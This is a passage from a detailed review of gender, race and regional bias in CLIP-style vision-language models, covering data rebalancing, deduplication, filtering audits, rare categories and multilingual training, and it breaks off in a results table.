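The researchers measured representation bias on 8,000 ImageNet pictures, mostly of objects and animals, by averaging the difference between the model's probabilities for "man" and "woman". A neutral model would score close to zero.

Training on more of the original data did not help, but balancing the data did. Balancing the proxies as well helped further, especially for models with longer embeddings and more training. The idealised theory of CLIP's loss offers a reason. In that theory, the gap between a picture's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman" is

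$$
\ln\frac{p(x\mid\text{“man”})}{p(x\mid\text{“woman”})}.
$$

A model will prefer "man" for a picture of a truck if trucks make up a larger share of the pictures captioned "man" than of those captioned "woman", regardless of the overall number of men. The representation bias that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured is therefore partly an association between gender and everyday objects, and balancing cars, tools and computers addresses it directly.

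The data in the final stage of training strongly influenced a model's preference, even when that stage was only 10% of the total. Fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore reduce representation bias with little additional training. For the same reason, fine-tuning a debiased model on ordinary web data could bring back the preference for "man".

### Association bias depends on total exposure

To measure association bias, the researchers used two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, and one of everyday scenes, MIAP. For each picture, the model assigned probabilities to an occupation's name and an empty caption. The researchers calculated the absolute gap between the occupation's average probability for men and for women, then averaged these gaps over all occupations.

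On the original data, longer training made this bias worse, probably because the models had more time to learn the data's associations. Balancing gender and occupation reduced it. The bias fell gradually as the share of training spent on balanced data grew, and whether that data came first or last made little difference.

Brief fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to remove occupational stereotypes, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start. One possible explanation for the contrast is that a model can stop favouring "man" on neutral pictures by shifting the embeddings of a few words, whereas unlearning stereotypes means changing the relationships between many occupation words and many visual features.

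Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well models trained on the three kinds of data labelled people as "man" or "woman". The models therefore did not become less biased by losing the ability to recognise gender.

### Why balancing proxies can backfire

Balancing the proxies led to worse association bias than balancing gender and occupation alone. This is surprising because balancing proxies was meant to break indirect links, such as the association of pilots with men through machinery.

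Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions probably compete with the original ones, so that M4 leaves a larger imbalance in occupations in order to reduce the imbalance in briefcases and cars. That explanation fits a method with soft penalties, but it fits less well with their choice of a value of η at which the conditions could be met. Comparing the remaining correlation between gender and occupation in the two rebalanced datasets would show whether they are right.

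They give another possible reason in a causal analysis. Balancing proxies is sure to remove the indirect link only if the list includes every proxy. Any proxies left out can carry more of the association than before. No list of 42 concepts could cover everything in web images that varies with gender, so adding a few more proxies may not reduce bias.

### Effects on classification and retrieval

Rebalancing improved image classification on average and made image-text retrieval worse, both with p-values below 10⁻⁵. The researchers traced this to the smaller number of people in the data. Few ImageNet pictures have labels relating to people, so a model benefits from seeing more of everything else. In COCO, which they used for retrieval, about 40% of images have captions that mention people. (This is a slight overcount, because the keyword search also matched a cat that "grooms itself" and a mother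 elephant.)

To check this explanation, the researchers removed pictures of people at random, without trying to balance the data. Classification again improved and retrieval got worse. The decline in retrieval therefore comes from having fewer pictures of people, not from gender balance itself, and someone editing a dataset might avoid it by adding or repeating images instead of removing them.

Another option is to rewrite the captions. In a small trial, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues kept the pictures but replaced words such as "she" and "gentlemen" with "the person" and "people", and model quality changed much less.

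### A longer run with SigLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained two SigLIP models for 10 billion examples each, one with rebalancing and one without. They first removed pairs whose captions matched their images poorly, and they used the version of M4 that includes proxies.

To test association bias, the researchers picked one picture of a man and one of a woman at random, and the model chose which one showed, for example, a nurse. The score is the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table gives the score for the most biased occupation.

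| Test images | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After rebalancing, it still did so about 65% of the time. This is progress on a difficult measure, since the worst occupation may be an outlier, but most of the bias remained. Given the earlier results, a model trained without the proxy conditions might have done better.

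These reductions are also much smaller than the 60–70% in Girrbach and colleagues' fit, which is another reason not to treat that figure as the effect of balancing the counts. The comparison is rough because the models, measures and labels all differ.

Labelling errors probably explain some of the remaining bias, since M4 can balance only the people and occupations that the classifier or the caption search finds, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried M4 on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records in which sex and income are already labelled. M4 reduced the gap between men and women in predicted high income from 18.6 to 9.1 percentage points. About half of the gap remained even with every record labelled, probably because other attributes, such as marital status, still differed between men and women. Two methods that adjust a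 finished classifier's decisions reduced the gap to below 1 point, though with more errors.

Quality did not drop in the SigLIP run. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In COCO retrieval, the share of images with a correct caption among the top five results rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, and the share of captions with the correct image among the top five rose from 73.4% to 73.7%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit better data and architecture with eliminating the drop in retrieval performance. Because they changed the loss function, the filtering and the length of training together, the experiment can't show which change was responsible. The gains are also small enough that a second pair of runs could reverse some of them.

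### More data without balancing

Collecting much more data might also help with a skewed dataset. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained SigLIP models of three sizes from scratch, training each size separately on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs from the web, without quality filtering or demographic balancing. Each training run used 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller datasets were repeated.

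The table shows how often each model preferred "male" to "female" for a random ImageNet picture.

| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Large | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Huge | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Increasing the data a hundredfold made almost no difference. Association bias did not fall either, on comparisons such as "nurse" against "doctor" and "secretary" against "manager". These results would be expected if the larger collection has the same proportions as the smaller one. They also weaken Berg and colleagues' finding that models trained on larger datasets have less bias, because their nine models differed in more than the amount of data.

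Wang and colleagues also test quality filtering more cleanly than comparisons of released models can. They trained large models on three English-language or filtered sets of 5 billion pairs, one chosen by CLIP scores, one by a classifier trained on web data, and one at random. Models trained on the filtered sets could do worse on measures of fairness and cultural diversity, while CLIP filtering improved results on standard Western-centred tests. Filtering therefore seems able to cause some of the harm that Ghate and colleagues suspected, though how much depends on the filter and the measure.

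Repeating examples did help with an imbalance between languages. Seven languages, including Telugu and Maori, together made up about 0.8% of the data. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1%, which increased Maori's share about a thousandfold. Retrieval improved significantly in these languages and got slightly worse in common ones. But the goal was to make the models more capable in those seven languages, so the result doesn't show that repeating pictures of female engineers would reduce association bias.

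### SigLIP 2

The developers of SigLIP 2, a family of released models, filtered the training data using Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method. Tschannen and colleagues report representation bias as the distance from an even split, so a score of 35.5 means that the model associated 85.5% of random images with "men". They also report a "disparity" score. The table compares models of the same size and resolution.

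| Size and resolution | Representation bias, SigLIP | Representation bias, SigLIP 2 | Disparity, SigLIP | Disparity, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, 256 pixels | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| L/16, 256 pixels | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| L/16, 384 pixels | 34.8 | 6.6 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| So400m/14, 224 pixels | 33.3 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| So400m/14, 384 pixels | 33.9 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 28.1 |

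The fall from 35.5 to 7.3 is much larger than any reduction in association bias in the earlier SigLIP run. At 7.3, the model associates about 57% of images more strongly with one gender than the other. However, the score measures how often a model associates images more with one gender, not by how much. If a model associates most images only slightly more with "man", a small shift in the word's embedding could change thousands of these results at once.

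Disparity is the largest gap in accuracy between income levels on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world. For example, a model may recognise a stove in a rich household but miss one in a poor household. The filtering targeted gender and its association with occupation, so there was little reason to expect it to narrow this gap. Collecting more data doesn't reliably narrow it either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, going from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs reduced disparity from 32.5 to 29.0 for the base model but increased it from 29.7 to 30.4 for the large one.

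Tschannen and colleagues designed SigLIP 2's training data to reduce association bias, but they do not report results for it. Their results are therefore good evidence about a model's default preference for "man", but not about whether it still associates nurses with women.

The new model also differs from the first SigLIP in more than its data. The training length (40 billion examples) and batch size match those in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), but Tschannen and colleagues also trained the model to write captions, locate objects in images, match partial views of a picture with the whole, and fill in hidden parts. They used a new tokenizer and took 10% of the pairs from non-English web pages, a mix that *No Filter* (2024) had recommended for cultural diversity.

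Multilingual data alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. A multilingual version of the first SigLIP had a representation bias of 37.3, compared with 7.2 for the SigLIP 2 model of the same size and resolution. Wang and colleagues' unbalanced models, which also used multilingual data, stayed near 85% "male" at every size. The debiased data is the most likely cause of the drop, especially since the earlier controlled experiments found an effect in the same direction. Retraining SigLIP 2 with the same tasks but without the filtering would show how much of the drop the filtering caused.

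The smallest models improved least, with scores between 16.6 and 20.0. Tschannen and colleagues attribute this to their size, and note that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also found less representation bias in larger models. However, size had little effect in the first SigLIP, where the base and large models scored 35.6 and 35.5.

Another possible cause is that only the base models went through a final round of 4 billion examples, in which a larger model helped select the training pairs. The selection favoured pairs from which the smaller model could learn most, rather than pairs that kept the genders balanced. Since representation bias depends heavily on the last data used in training, this round could have undone part of the debiasing. Measuring bias in the base models just before and after the round would test this explanation.

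### How deduplication can widen group gaps

Web datasets contain many copies of the same pictures. *VL-Dedup* (2026) cites an estimate of about 700 million duplicate images in LAION-2B. Removing duplicates reduces the compute needed for training. Some methods also remove "semantic duplicates", which are different pictures with nearly the same content.

One such method, SemDeDup, uses a trained model to turn every image into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into clusters. Within each cluster, it treats images above a chosen similarity as duplicates and keeps only the one farthest from the cluster's centre. Clustering is necessary because checking every pair of images in LAION-400M would take more than 10¹⁷ comparisons. With 50,000 clusters of equal size, the number falls to about 3 trillion.

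Deduplication removes more images from groups with more near-copies. Suppose a cluster has 80 pictures of female nurses, all variations on 20 stock photographs, and 20 distinct pictures of male nurses. Keeping one version of each picture would leave 20 of women and 20 of men, balancing the cluster. If the near-copies were mostly of the less common group, the imbalance would grow. An embedding model that is worse at distinguishing between pictures of one group will also mark more of them as duplicates.

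In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how deduplication affects CLIP. They trained one model on the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that they could still download, one on the half that SemDeDup kept, and one on a half chosen by their own method, FairDeDup.

FairDeDup finds duplicates in the same way but uses a different rule to decide which image to keep. The user first lists groups that should appear in the data. Slyman and colleagues used 110 descriptions, such as "old Black woman" and "young Latino man", and computed an average text embedding for each. As the algorithm works through a cluster, it tracks the average similarity between each description and the images it has kept. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the description with the lowest average.

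For example, suppose the images kept so far from a cluster of doctors have an average similarity of 0.25 to "man" and 0.21 to "woman". If the next three duplicates have similarities of 0.19, 0.23 and 0.27 to "woman", the algorithm keeps the one with 0.27. It tracks each cluster separately so that extra pictures of female nurses can't make up for missing pictures of female doctors. This gives it some control over associations without occupation labels.

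### Results on FACET and FairFace

FACET contains pictures of people in 52 categories, such as occupations. Slyman and colleagues measured the gap between groups in how often the model identified the right category. On FairFace, they ran image searches for 240 descriptions, such as "a smart person", and calculated MaxSkew by comparing each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of the collection. Lower scores are better on both measures.

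| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, gender, average gap | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| FACET, gender, largest gap | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| FACET, skin tone, average gap | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| FACET, skin tone, largest gap | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| FACET, middle-aged and younger, average gap | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| FACET, middle-aged and older, average gap | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
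| FairFace, gender, MaxSkew | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| FairFace, race, MaxSkew | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| FairFace, age, MaxSkew | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

SemDeDup made every gender score in the table worse, while its effects on race, skin tone and age were mixed. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on gender, race and skin tone, but it mostly just limited the increase in gender bias. Its FairFace gender score and average FACET gender gap were still slightly worse than those of the model trained on all the data. Its clearest improvement over that model was on race in image search.

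Performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the increase in gender bias. All three models put the correct ImageNet category among their top five answers about 90% of the time. In COCO searches, the right image was in the top five results 63.3% of the time for the model trained on all the data, 63.2% for SemDeDup and 62.6% for FairDeDup.

The choice of descriptions may explain the age results. Of the 110 descriptions, 26 are of old people, 58 are of young people, children or babies, and none are of middle-aged people. FairDeDup may have increased the number of younger people because so many of the descriptions are of them. The user's list of descriptions works like M4's target shares, and an uneven list can introduce an imbalance of its own.

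Slyman and colleagues also applied both methods to FACET's images and used human labels to count the people in each group. The share of people who did not present as masculine fell from 32.92% to 31.91% with SemDeDup and to 32.29% with FairDeDup. The shares of people with darker skin and of people outside the middle age group followed the same pattern. FairDeDup reduced these groups' shares less than SemDeDup did, but it did not raise any of them above its original level.

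These changes in the data are small compared with the 24% rise in gender MaxSkew after SemDeDup. LAION-400M may have changed more than FACET did, or the rise may partly reflect chance differences between single training runs. The deduplicated models also trained for fewer steps and saw about half as many examples as the full-data model, because each model made 16 passes through its data. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup is fairer because both models trained on datasets of the same size.

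FairDeDup also balances groups only within each cluster. If the embedding model puts male dancers in one cluster and female dancers in another, the algorithm cannot choose between men and women in either cluster. This is most likely when the embedding model already gives gender a lot of weight when comparing pictures, which is the kind of bias an editor would want to remove.

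## Dataset audits and the problem of rare categories

No form of rebalancing can supply examples that a dataset lacks. FairDeDup cannot keep a picture of a female doctor from a cluster that has none, and M4 cannot give weight to an image-text pair that doesn't exist. This limit matters most for rare categories, which are groups, or combinations of a group and a concept, with few or no examples. Audits of existing datasets have found many such categories, and that common filtering steps can make them rarer.

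### The arithmetic of rare cells

Suppose a collection has 1 million pairs, each with a picture of one person. One group makes up 0.5% of the people, and 0.1% of the pictures show a particular occupation. If group and occupation are unrelated, the expected number of pictures with both is

$$
1{,}000{,}000\times 0.005\times 0.001=5.
$$

Each combination of a group and an occupation is a cell. This cell has 5 pictures, and the cell for everyone else in the occupation has 995.

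An editor might want the group to make up half of the dataset and half of the occupation. If the editor drops pictures of everyone else, 10,000 pairs remain out of 1 million, and only 10 of them show the occupation. If the editor repeats pictures of the group, each one must appear 199 times. The model can then memorise five faces and their backgrounds without learning anything general about the group in that job. The copies also interfere with CLIP's loss, because a batch of 32,000 pairs would contain about three copies of each repeated picture, and the loss would treat each copy's caption as a wrong answer for the others. Reweighting avoids that interference, but half of the occupation's weight would still come from five photographs.

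A less ambitious editor might leave the group at 0.5% and try only to remove its association with occupations. That goal calls for five pictures, but small counts vary by chance. Even if no stereotype had influenced the data, the group would have two pictures or fewer in about one in eight occupations this rare, and none in about one in 150. A count of two is therefore weak evidence that anything needs correcting.

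Reweighting cannot fix an empty cell, because any weight times zero is zero. The group's rate in the occupation stays at zero, so the only way to equalise the rates is to remove the occupation for everyone. M4 would probably leave the gap, because the covariance would be only 0.000005, well within any practical tolerance.

An audit that combines two genders, seven racial categories, four age bands and 1,000 occupations has 56,000 cells, or an average of about 18 pictures per cell in a collection of 1 million. The real distribution is much less even. If a racial category makes up 0.5% of an occupation's 1,000 pictures and divides equally by gender and age band, each of its eight subgroups has an expected 0.6 pictures, and more than half of those cells will be empty.

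Larger datasets help. With 400 million image-text pairs, the original cell would have about 2,000 pictures instead of 5. But the number of possible combinations is also enormous. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* used 21,718 words that each appear more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. These words form about 236 million pairs, and the paper describes balancing all concept combinations as intractable.

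### How accuracy depends on frequency

Scarcity also limits what a model can recognise. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appear in the training data of various models. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. The table gives the average classification accuracy of three CLIP models with the same architecture.

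| Training data | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Each tenfold increase adds about 10 percentage points for the CC12M model and about 6 for the LAION-400M model. The same gain therefore takes far fewer new pairs for a rare concept than for a common one. If the pattern held for pictures of people, going from 5 to 50 pictures would help about as much as going from 500 to 5,000.

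These figures compare different concepts, and rare ones may also be harder to recognise. As a partial check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and the pattern remained. They did not vary the number of images of one concept and retrain, so the slope is only a rough guide to how much new images would help. The LAION-400M model was right about half the time on concepts in the zero column, probably because the counting method missed some examples and because related concepts help.

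Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. A small OpenAI CLIP model scored 63.3% on ImageNet and 33.5% on this test. The gap was smaller for a much larger model trained on DFN data, which scored 83.4% and 71.9%.

An editor can't count on another web crawl to supply concepts that the first one lacks. Udandarao and colleagues compared four datasets and found that their concept frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets differ greatly in size and in how their creators selected the data.

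### Combinations that a model has never seen

An empty cell would matter less if a model could combine what it had learned separately about a group and an occupation. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* that CLIP can do this with objects. They took two standard retrieval tests and selected the captions and pictures whose objects had never all appeared together in a model's training data. The models retrieved pictures from captions about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones.

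Performance followed the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

$$
f_{\text{avg}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}.
$$

If one object appears in 5,000 pairs and another in 1,000, the geometric mean is about 2,236, whether or not they ever appear together. An editor working on this principle would need enough pictures of each group and each occupation, but not of every combination. In the earlier example, that means covering 56 groups and 1,000 occupations rather than all 56,000 combinations.

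*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence* reports less encouraging results for paired objects. On its generated pictures, CLIP's accuracy on the main object was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information than for the 5% with the highest. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely object onto a real photograph also reduced accuracy, by up to 10 points.

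The two sets of results are compatible. In Wiedemer and colleagues' test, the caption names the objects, so a model can search for each one and combine the matches. In the other test, the model has to recognise one object while an unfamiliar neighbouring object suggests a different answer. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new if its objects had never all appeared together, so some pairs within a larger combination may have been familiar.

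Neither study tested people. Even if CLIP can find a "female beekeeper" without having seen one, it may still place the word "beekeeper" closer to men. Combining concepts well would reduce errors on rare groups, but it would not by itself remove an association the model learned from the other cells.

Editing can also improve results on one test without fixing the underlying problem. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with pasted objects reduced the accuracy gap on new pasted pictures from 10 points to 1, but on the fully generated pictures it made almost no difference compared with fine-tuning on ordinary photographs.

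### ImageNet's people categories

ImageNet is small enough for people to inspect and label its categories, but even there, anyone trying to balance them soon runs out of images. The full dataset has about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 describe people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) examines these 2,832 categories and then plans how to balance them.

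Twelve graduate students first flagged 1,593 categories whose names were offensive, such as slurs, or could cause offence if misapplied, such as religions. Crowd workers then rated each remaining category from 1 to 5 for how easily they could picture it. Yang and colleagues recommended training only on categories with an average rating of at least 4, because a photograph can't show that someone is a philanthropist or a policyholder.

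| Stage | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All people categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe names | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing categories that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| With at least 100 images | 139 | not reported |

The researchers had crowd workers label perceived gender, skin colour and age in 100 images from each of the last 139 categories. Dark skin averaged only 6.2% across categories. The exceptions were mostly stereotypical, such as rappers (66.4%) and basketball players (34.5%). "First lady" reached 51.9%, but most of its pictures were of Michelle Obama, so a high percentage can reflect little more than one person.

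Yang and colleagues proposed removing images from over-represented groups until each group's share of a category matched a target. They estimated that this could give equal shares of men and women in 131 categories, of three skin colours in 117, and of three adult age bands in 81. Balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few images. The 158 surviving categories average about 850 images each, so by a rough calculation, a category in which 6.2% of images show people with dark skin would have about 50 such images. Equal shares of the three skin colours would then leave about 150 images, before any balancing by gender.

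The 1,000-category ImageNet benchmark would not change, because only three of its categories describe people. Yang and colleagues measured how much data would be lost to balancing, but they did not train a model on the balanced images, so their audit does not show how much bias balancing removes.

### What a CLIP-based filter removes

Developers of web datasets often use CLIP itself to filter training data. *Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and compared the percentage of each group's pairs that it kept. Overall, the filter kept 30% of pairs.

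CommonPool has no demographic labels, so the researchers inferred them by running Amazon's face-analysis service on 100,000 images and keeping the about 11,000 that contained exactly one detected face. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so women's share of the faces fell from about 41% to 38%.

A second labelling method compared the faces with a database of people who had reported their own gender and race. It gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women, which supports the result. However, the method used CLIP's embeddings, so it is not fully independent of the filter.

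The researchers call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes more data from groups that are already scarce. The pattern does not hold for every group. Pictures of Black people had the highest pass rate and pictures of Asian people the lowest, while pictures of White people, who made up two-thirds of the faces, fell in between. Pictures of girls passed more often than pictures of boys among children and teenagers, but pictures of men passed more often than pictures of women among older people.

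Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Some stereotypical combinations also passed more often. Captions with "career" or "technology" were more likely to pass if they also contained a word for men than if they contained a word for women. The filter can therefore strengthen association bias as well as change how often groups appear.

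Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. These figures imply that only about 20% of captions in other languages passed, and that English rose to about 57% of the filtered data. The gap is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained the filtering model mainly on English text.

The audit cannot show that the filter rejects a picture because of the person in it. Pictures of some groups may come more often from websites with poor captions, and even an unbiased filter would remove those pictures. Either way, the training data loses more pictures of these groups. The researchers did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered pairs, so they did not measure how much these changes affect the embeddings.

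### The cost of training only on English

*No Filter* measured the effect of keeping only English pairs by training SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each from three versions of WebLI: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and the same multilingual pairs with captions machine-translated into English. It repeated the training on each version with three random seeds.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
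|---|---|---|---|
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Everyday objects by region (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding captions for images | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

English-only training did best on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and worst on the three more global tests. The English-only model sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower.

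With English-only training, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for the poorest households and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points. Without translation, global data barely changed average accuracy on household items. Since the test used English labels, the model may have needed English captions to connect the added images with those labels.

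These tests measure whether a model can recognise things from different places and income levels, and the researchers distinguish this from social stereotypes. A model could learn what stoves look like in poor households and still associate cooking with women.

Wang and colleagues compared training on 10 billion and 100 billion distinct image-text pairs, repeating the smaller dataset so that both runs used the same amount of compute. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on a large model's image embeddings to predict where Dollar Street photographs came from, using ten examples per place. Accuracy was 35.9% with the smaller dataset and 41.7% with the larger one. They found no significant difference on standard Western-centred tests. Distinct pictures therefore seem to help most with uncommon content, although more data did not reduce gender bias in the same study.

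### How "Indian" hides regional gaps

Whether a category is rare depends on how finely an editor divides the data. FairFace, the face dataset used in many of the tests described earlier, has seven racial categories, one of which is "Indian". A dataset could meet a target for Indian people and still contain almost no one from north-east India.

Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFairFace*, tried to collect equal numbers of faces from India's 28 states and 8 union territories. They searched Wikimedia Commons for openly licensed photographs of people with a recorded link to each region, such as a birthplace or school, then searched the web to fill the gaps. The table gives the number of images they found for six regions.

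| Region | Men, Wikimedia | Women, Wikimedia | Men, web search | Women, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra | 1,109 | 1,253 | 62 | 75 |
| Kerala | 357 | 363 | 70 | 80 |
| Assam | 66 | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Nagaland | 5 | 5 | 79 | 69 |
| Sikkim | 1 | 1 | 57 | 62 |
| Dadra and Nagar Haveli and Daman and Diu | 1 | 1 | 23 | 12 |

Mohsin and colleagues aimed for 100 pictures of men and 100 of women per region. When they had fewer, they added flipped, rotated, cropped or recoloured copies. The last region in the table had only 13 pictures of women, so at least 87 of its 100 must be altered copies. The totals are balanced, but the pictures of women from this territory would give a model far less variety than those of women from Maharashtra.

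Mohsin and colleagues then used several CLIP-style models to search their balanced collection for "Indian person". Five regions, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, supplied about 45% to 50% of the top 500 results with OpenCLIP, SigLIP and MetaCLIP models, compared with an expected 14%. Nagaland, Mizoram and Sikkim each appeared one to three times, whereas evenly spread results would include about 14 pictures from each.

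In another test, a model chose between "Indian candidate" and "foreign candidate" for each face. A small OpenAI CLIP model chose "Indian" for 87% of the faces from Assam but only 22% of those from Arunachal Pradesh. Every face in this test was from India, so a model that always chose "Indian" would score 100%. The differences between regions are therefore more informative than the scores.

The Wikimedia counts do not explain these results well. Puducherry was one of the five dominant regions even though Wikimedia had only 17 pictures from it, and Maharashtra was not one of the five. The models' training data may have a different distribution, or the models may rely on features that people associate with India as a whole. Mohsin and colleagues reduced the bias post hoc, without retraining any model, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

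### Labels, privacy and consent

Before adding images to a rare category, an editor must know who belongs in it. Yang and colleagues listed the characteristics that US anti-discrimination law protects, including religion, national origin, sexual orientation and disability. They judged that annotators could label only perceived skin colour, gender and age from photographs. Any classifier built to identify gay people or Catholics in photographs would mostly detect stereotypes.

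Captions can supply some of the missing information, but only when someone chose to mention it, and they can also mislead. *Who's in and who's out?* dropped the words "black" and "white" from its analysis after finding that they mostly described clothes. Similarly, Yang and colleagues note that a search for "Bahamian" tends to return people in traditional costume, because those are the most distinctive pictures. An editor who fills a rare category with these pictures may teach the model to recognise the costume instead of the group. The web searches for IndicFairFace carried the same risk.

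Girrbach and colleagues' comparison of annotators showed that people often disagree about the racial labels on photographs. For gender, Yang and colleagues used "male", "female" and "unsure", with "unsure" covering both unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression. The "birth" category had the most "unsure" labels because newborns give few clues to their gender. Yang and colleagues' plan for balancing gender ignored the "unsure" label, so it could not increase the representation of non-binary people.

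Wrong labels may also distress the people in the photographs, so Yang and colleagues decided not to publish theirs. They proposed a website that would return a balanced set of images without revealing anyone's label. Someone could still infer labels by checking which images were missing, so the site would randomly withhold 10% of the smallest group and require at least 10 images per group. These precautions make small groups even smaller. Withholding the labels also prevents outsiders from using them to measure a model's error rate for each group.

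### Filling the gaps

Targeted collection adds real pictures where they are missing. If accuracy does depend on the logarithm of the image count, a few dozen varied photographs could improve accuracy on a rare category more than thousands would on a common one. But someone has to find and check the photographs, and Yang and colleagues considered targeted collection impractical for ImageNet because its creators had already searched widely and search engines have biases. Wiedemer and colleagues' results suggest that starting with groups and occupations that are rare overall, before trying to fill every combination, could reduce the work.

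Wider language coverage is easier to automate. It lowered the *No Filter* models' scores by about 2 points on ImageNet and 5 on COCO, but training on global data first and then briefly on English pairs recovered those points. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that a model's default preference for "man" depends strongly on the data it is trained on last, so the final English stage could bring that preference back unless its data is gender-balanced too.

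Developers can also improve language coverage without collecting images. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) describes a method that retrains only the first few layers of the text encoder, using 1 million captions translated into ten other languages, in about five hours on one graphics card. The method may improve how a model processes captions in other languages, but without images it can't train the image encoder to recognize unfamiliar objects or ceremonies.

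Consented photography addresses both privacy and labelling, since participants can describe themselves and agree to how others use their pictures, but it is hard to do at scale. FHIBE, one such dataset listed by Mohsin and colleagues, has about 1,900 people from 81 countries, an average of about 23 per country. In the example at the start of this section, raising the group from 5 pictures to 995 in one occupation would take 990 new photographs. Doing the same for 100 occupations, with a different person in each picture, would take about 50 times as many participants as FHIBE has. Collections the size of FHIBE are therefore more useful for testing models than for balancing their training data, and the cost of photographing so many more people is one reason researchers have turned to synthetic images.

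## Experiments that edit or generate images of people

An image generator can place a man or a woman in almost any scene, which could fill gaps in rare categories. It could also address another weakness of rebalancing, that models can pick up gender from unlabelled cues.

### Cues that balanced labels leave behind

The early evidence comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which Ross and colleagues cited alongside their proposal. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with what people are doing. They then measured leakage, which is how often a second classifier can guess a person's gender from the objects or activities listed for the picture. They tested the second classifier on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

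The second classifier can use either the true labels or the model's predictions. Predictions contain mistakes, and random mistakes make gender harder to guess, so Wang and colleagues corrupted the true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the predictions. The model's bias amplification at accuracy *a* is then

$$
\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a),
$$

where λ_M is the percentage of correct guesses from the predictions and λ_D the percentage from the corrupted labels. They compared models trained on the original data with models trained on balanced subsets, in which each object or activity appears about equally often with men and with women. Mean average precision, in the last column, measures how well the model does its actual job.

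| Training pictures | Men / women | Guessed from corrupted labels | Guessed from predictions | Amplification | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 58.2 |
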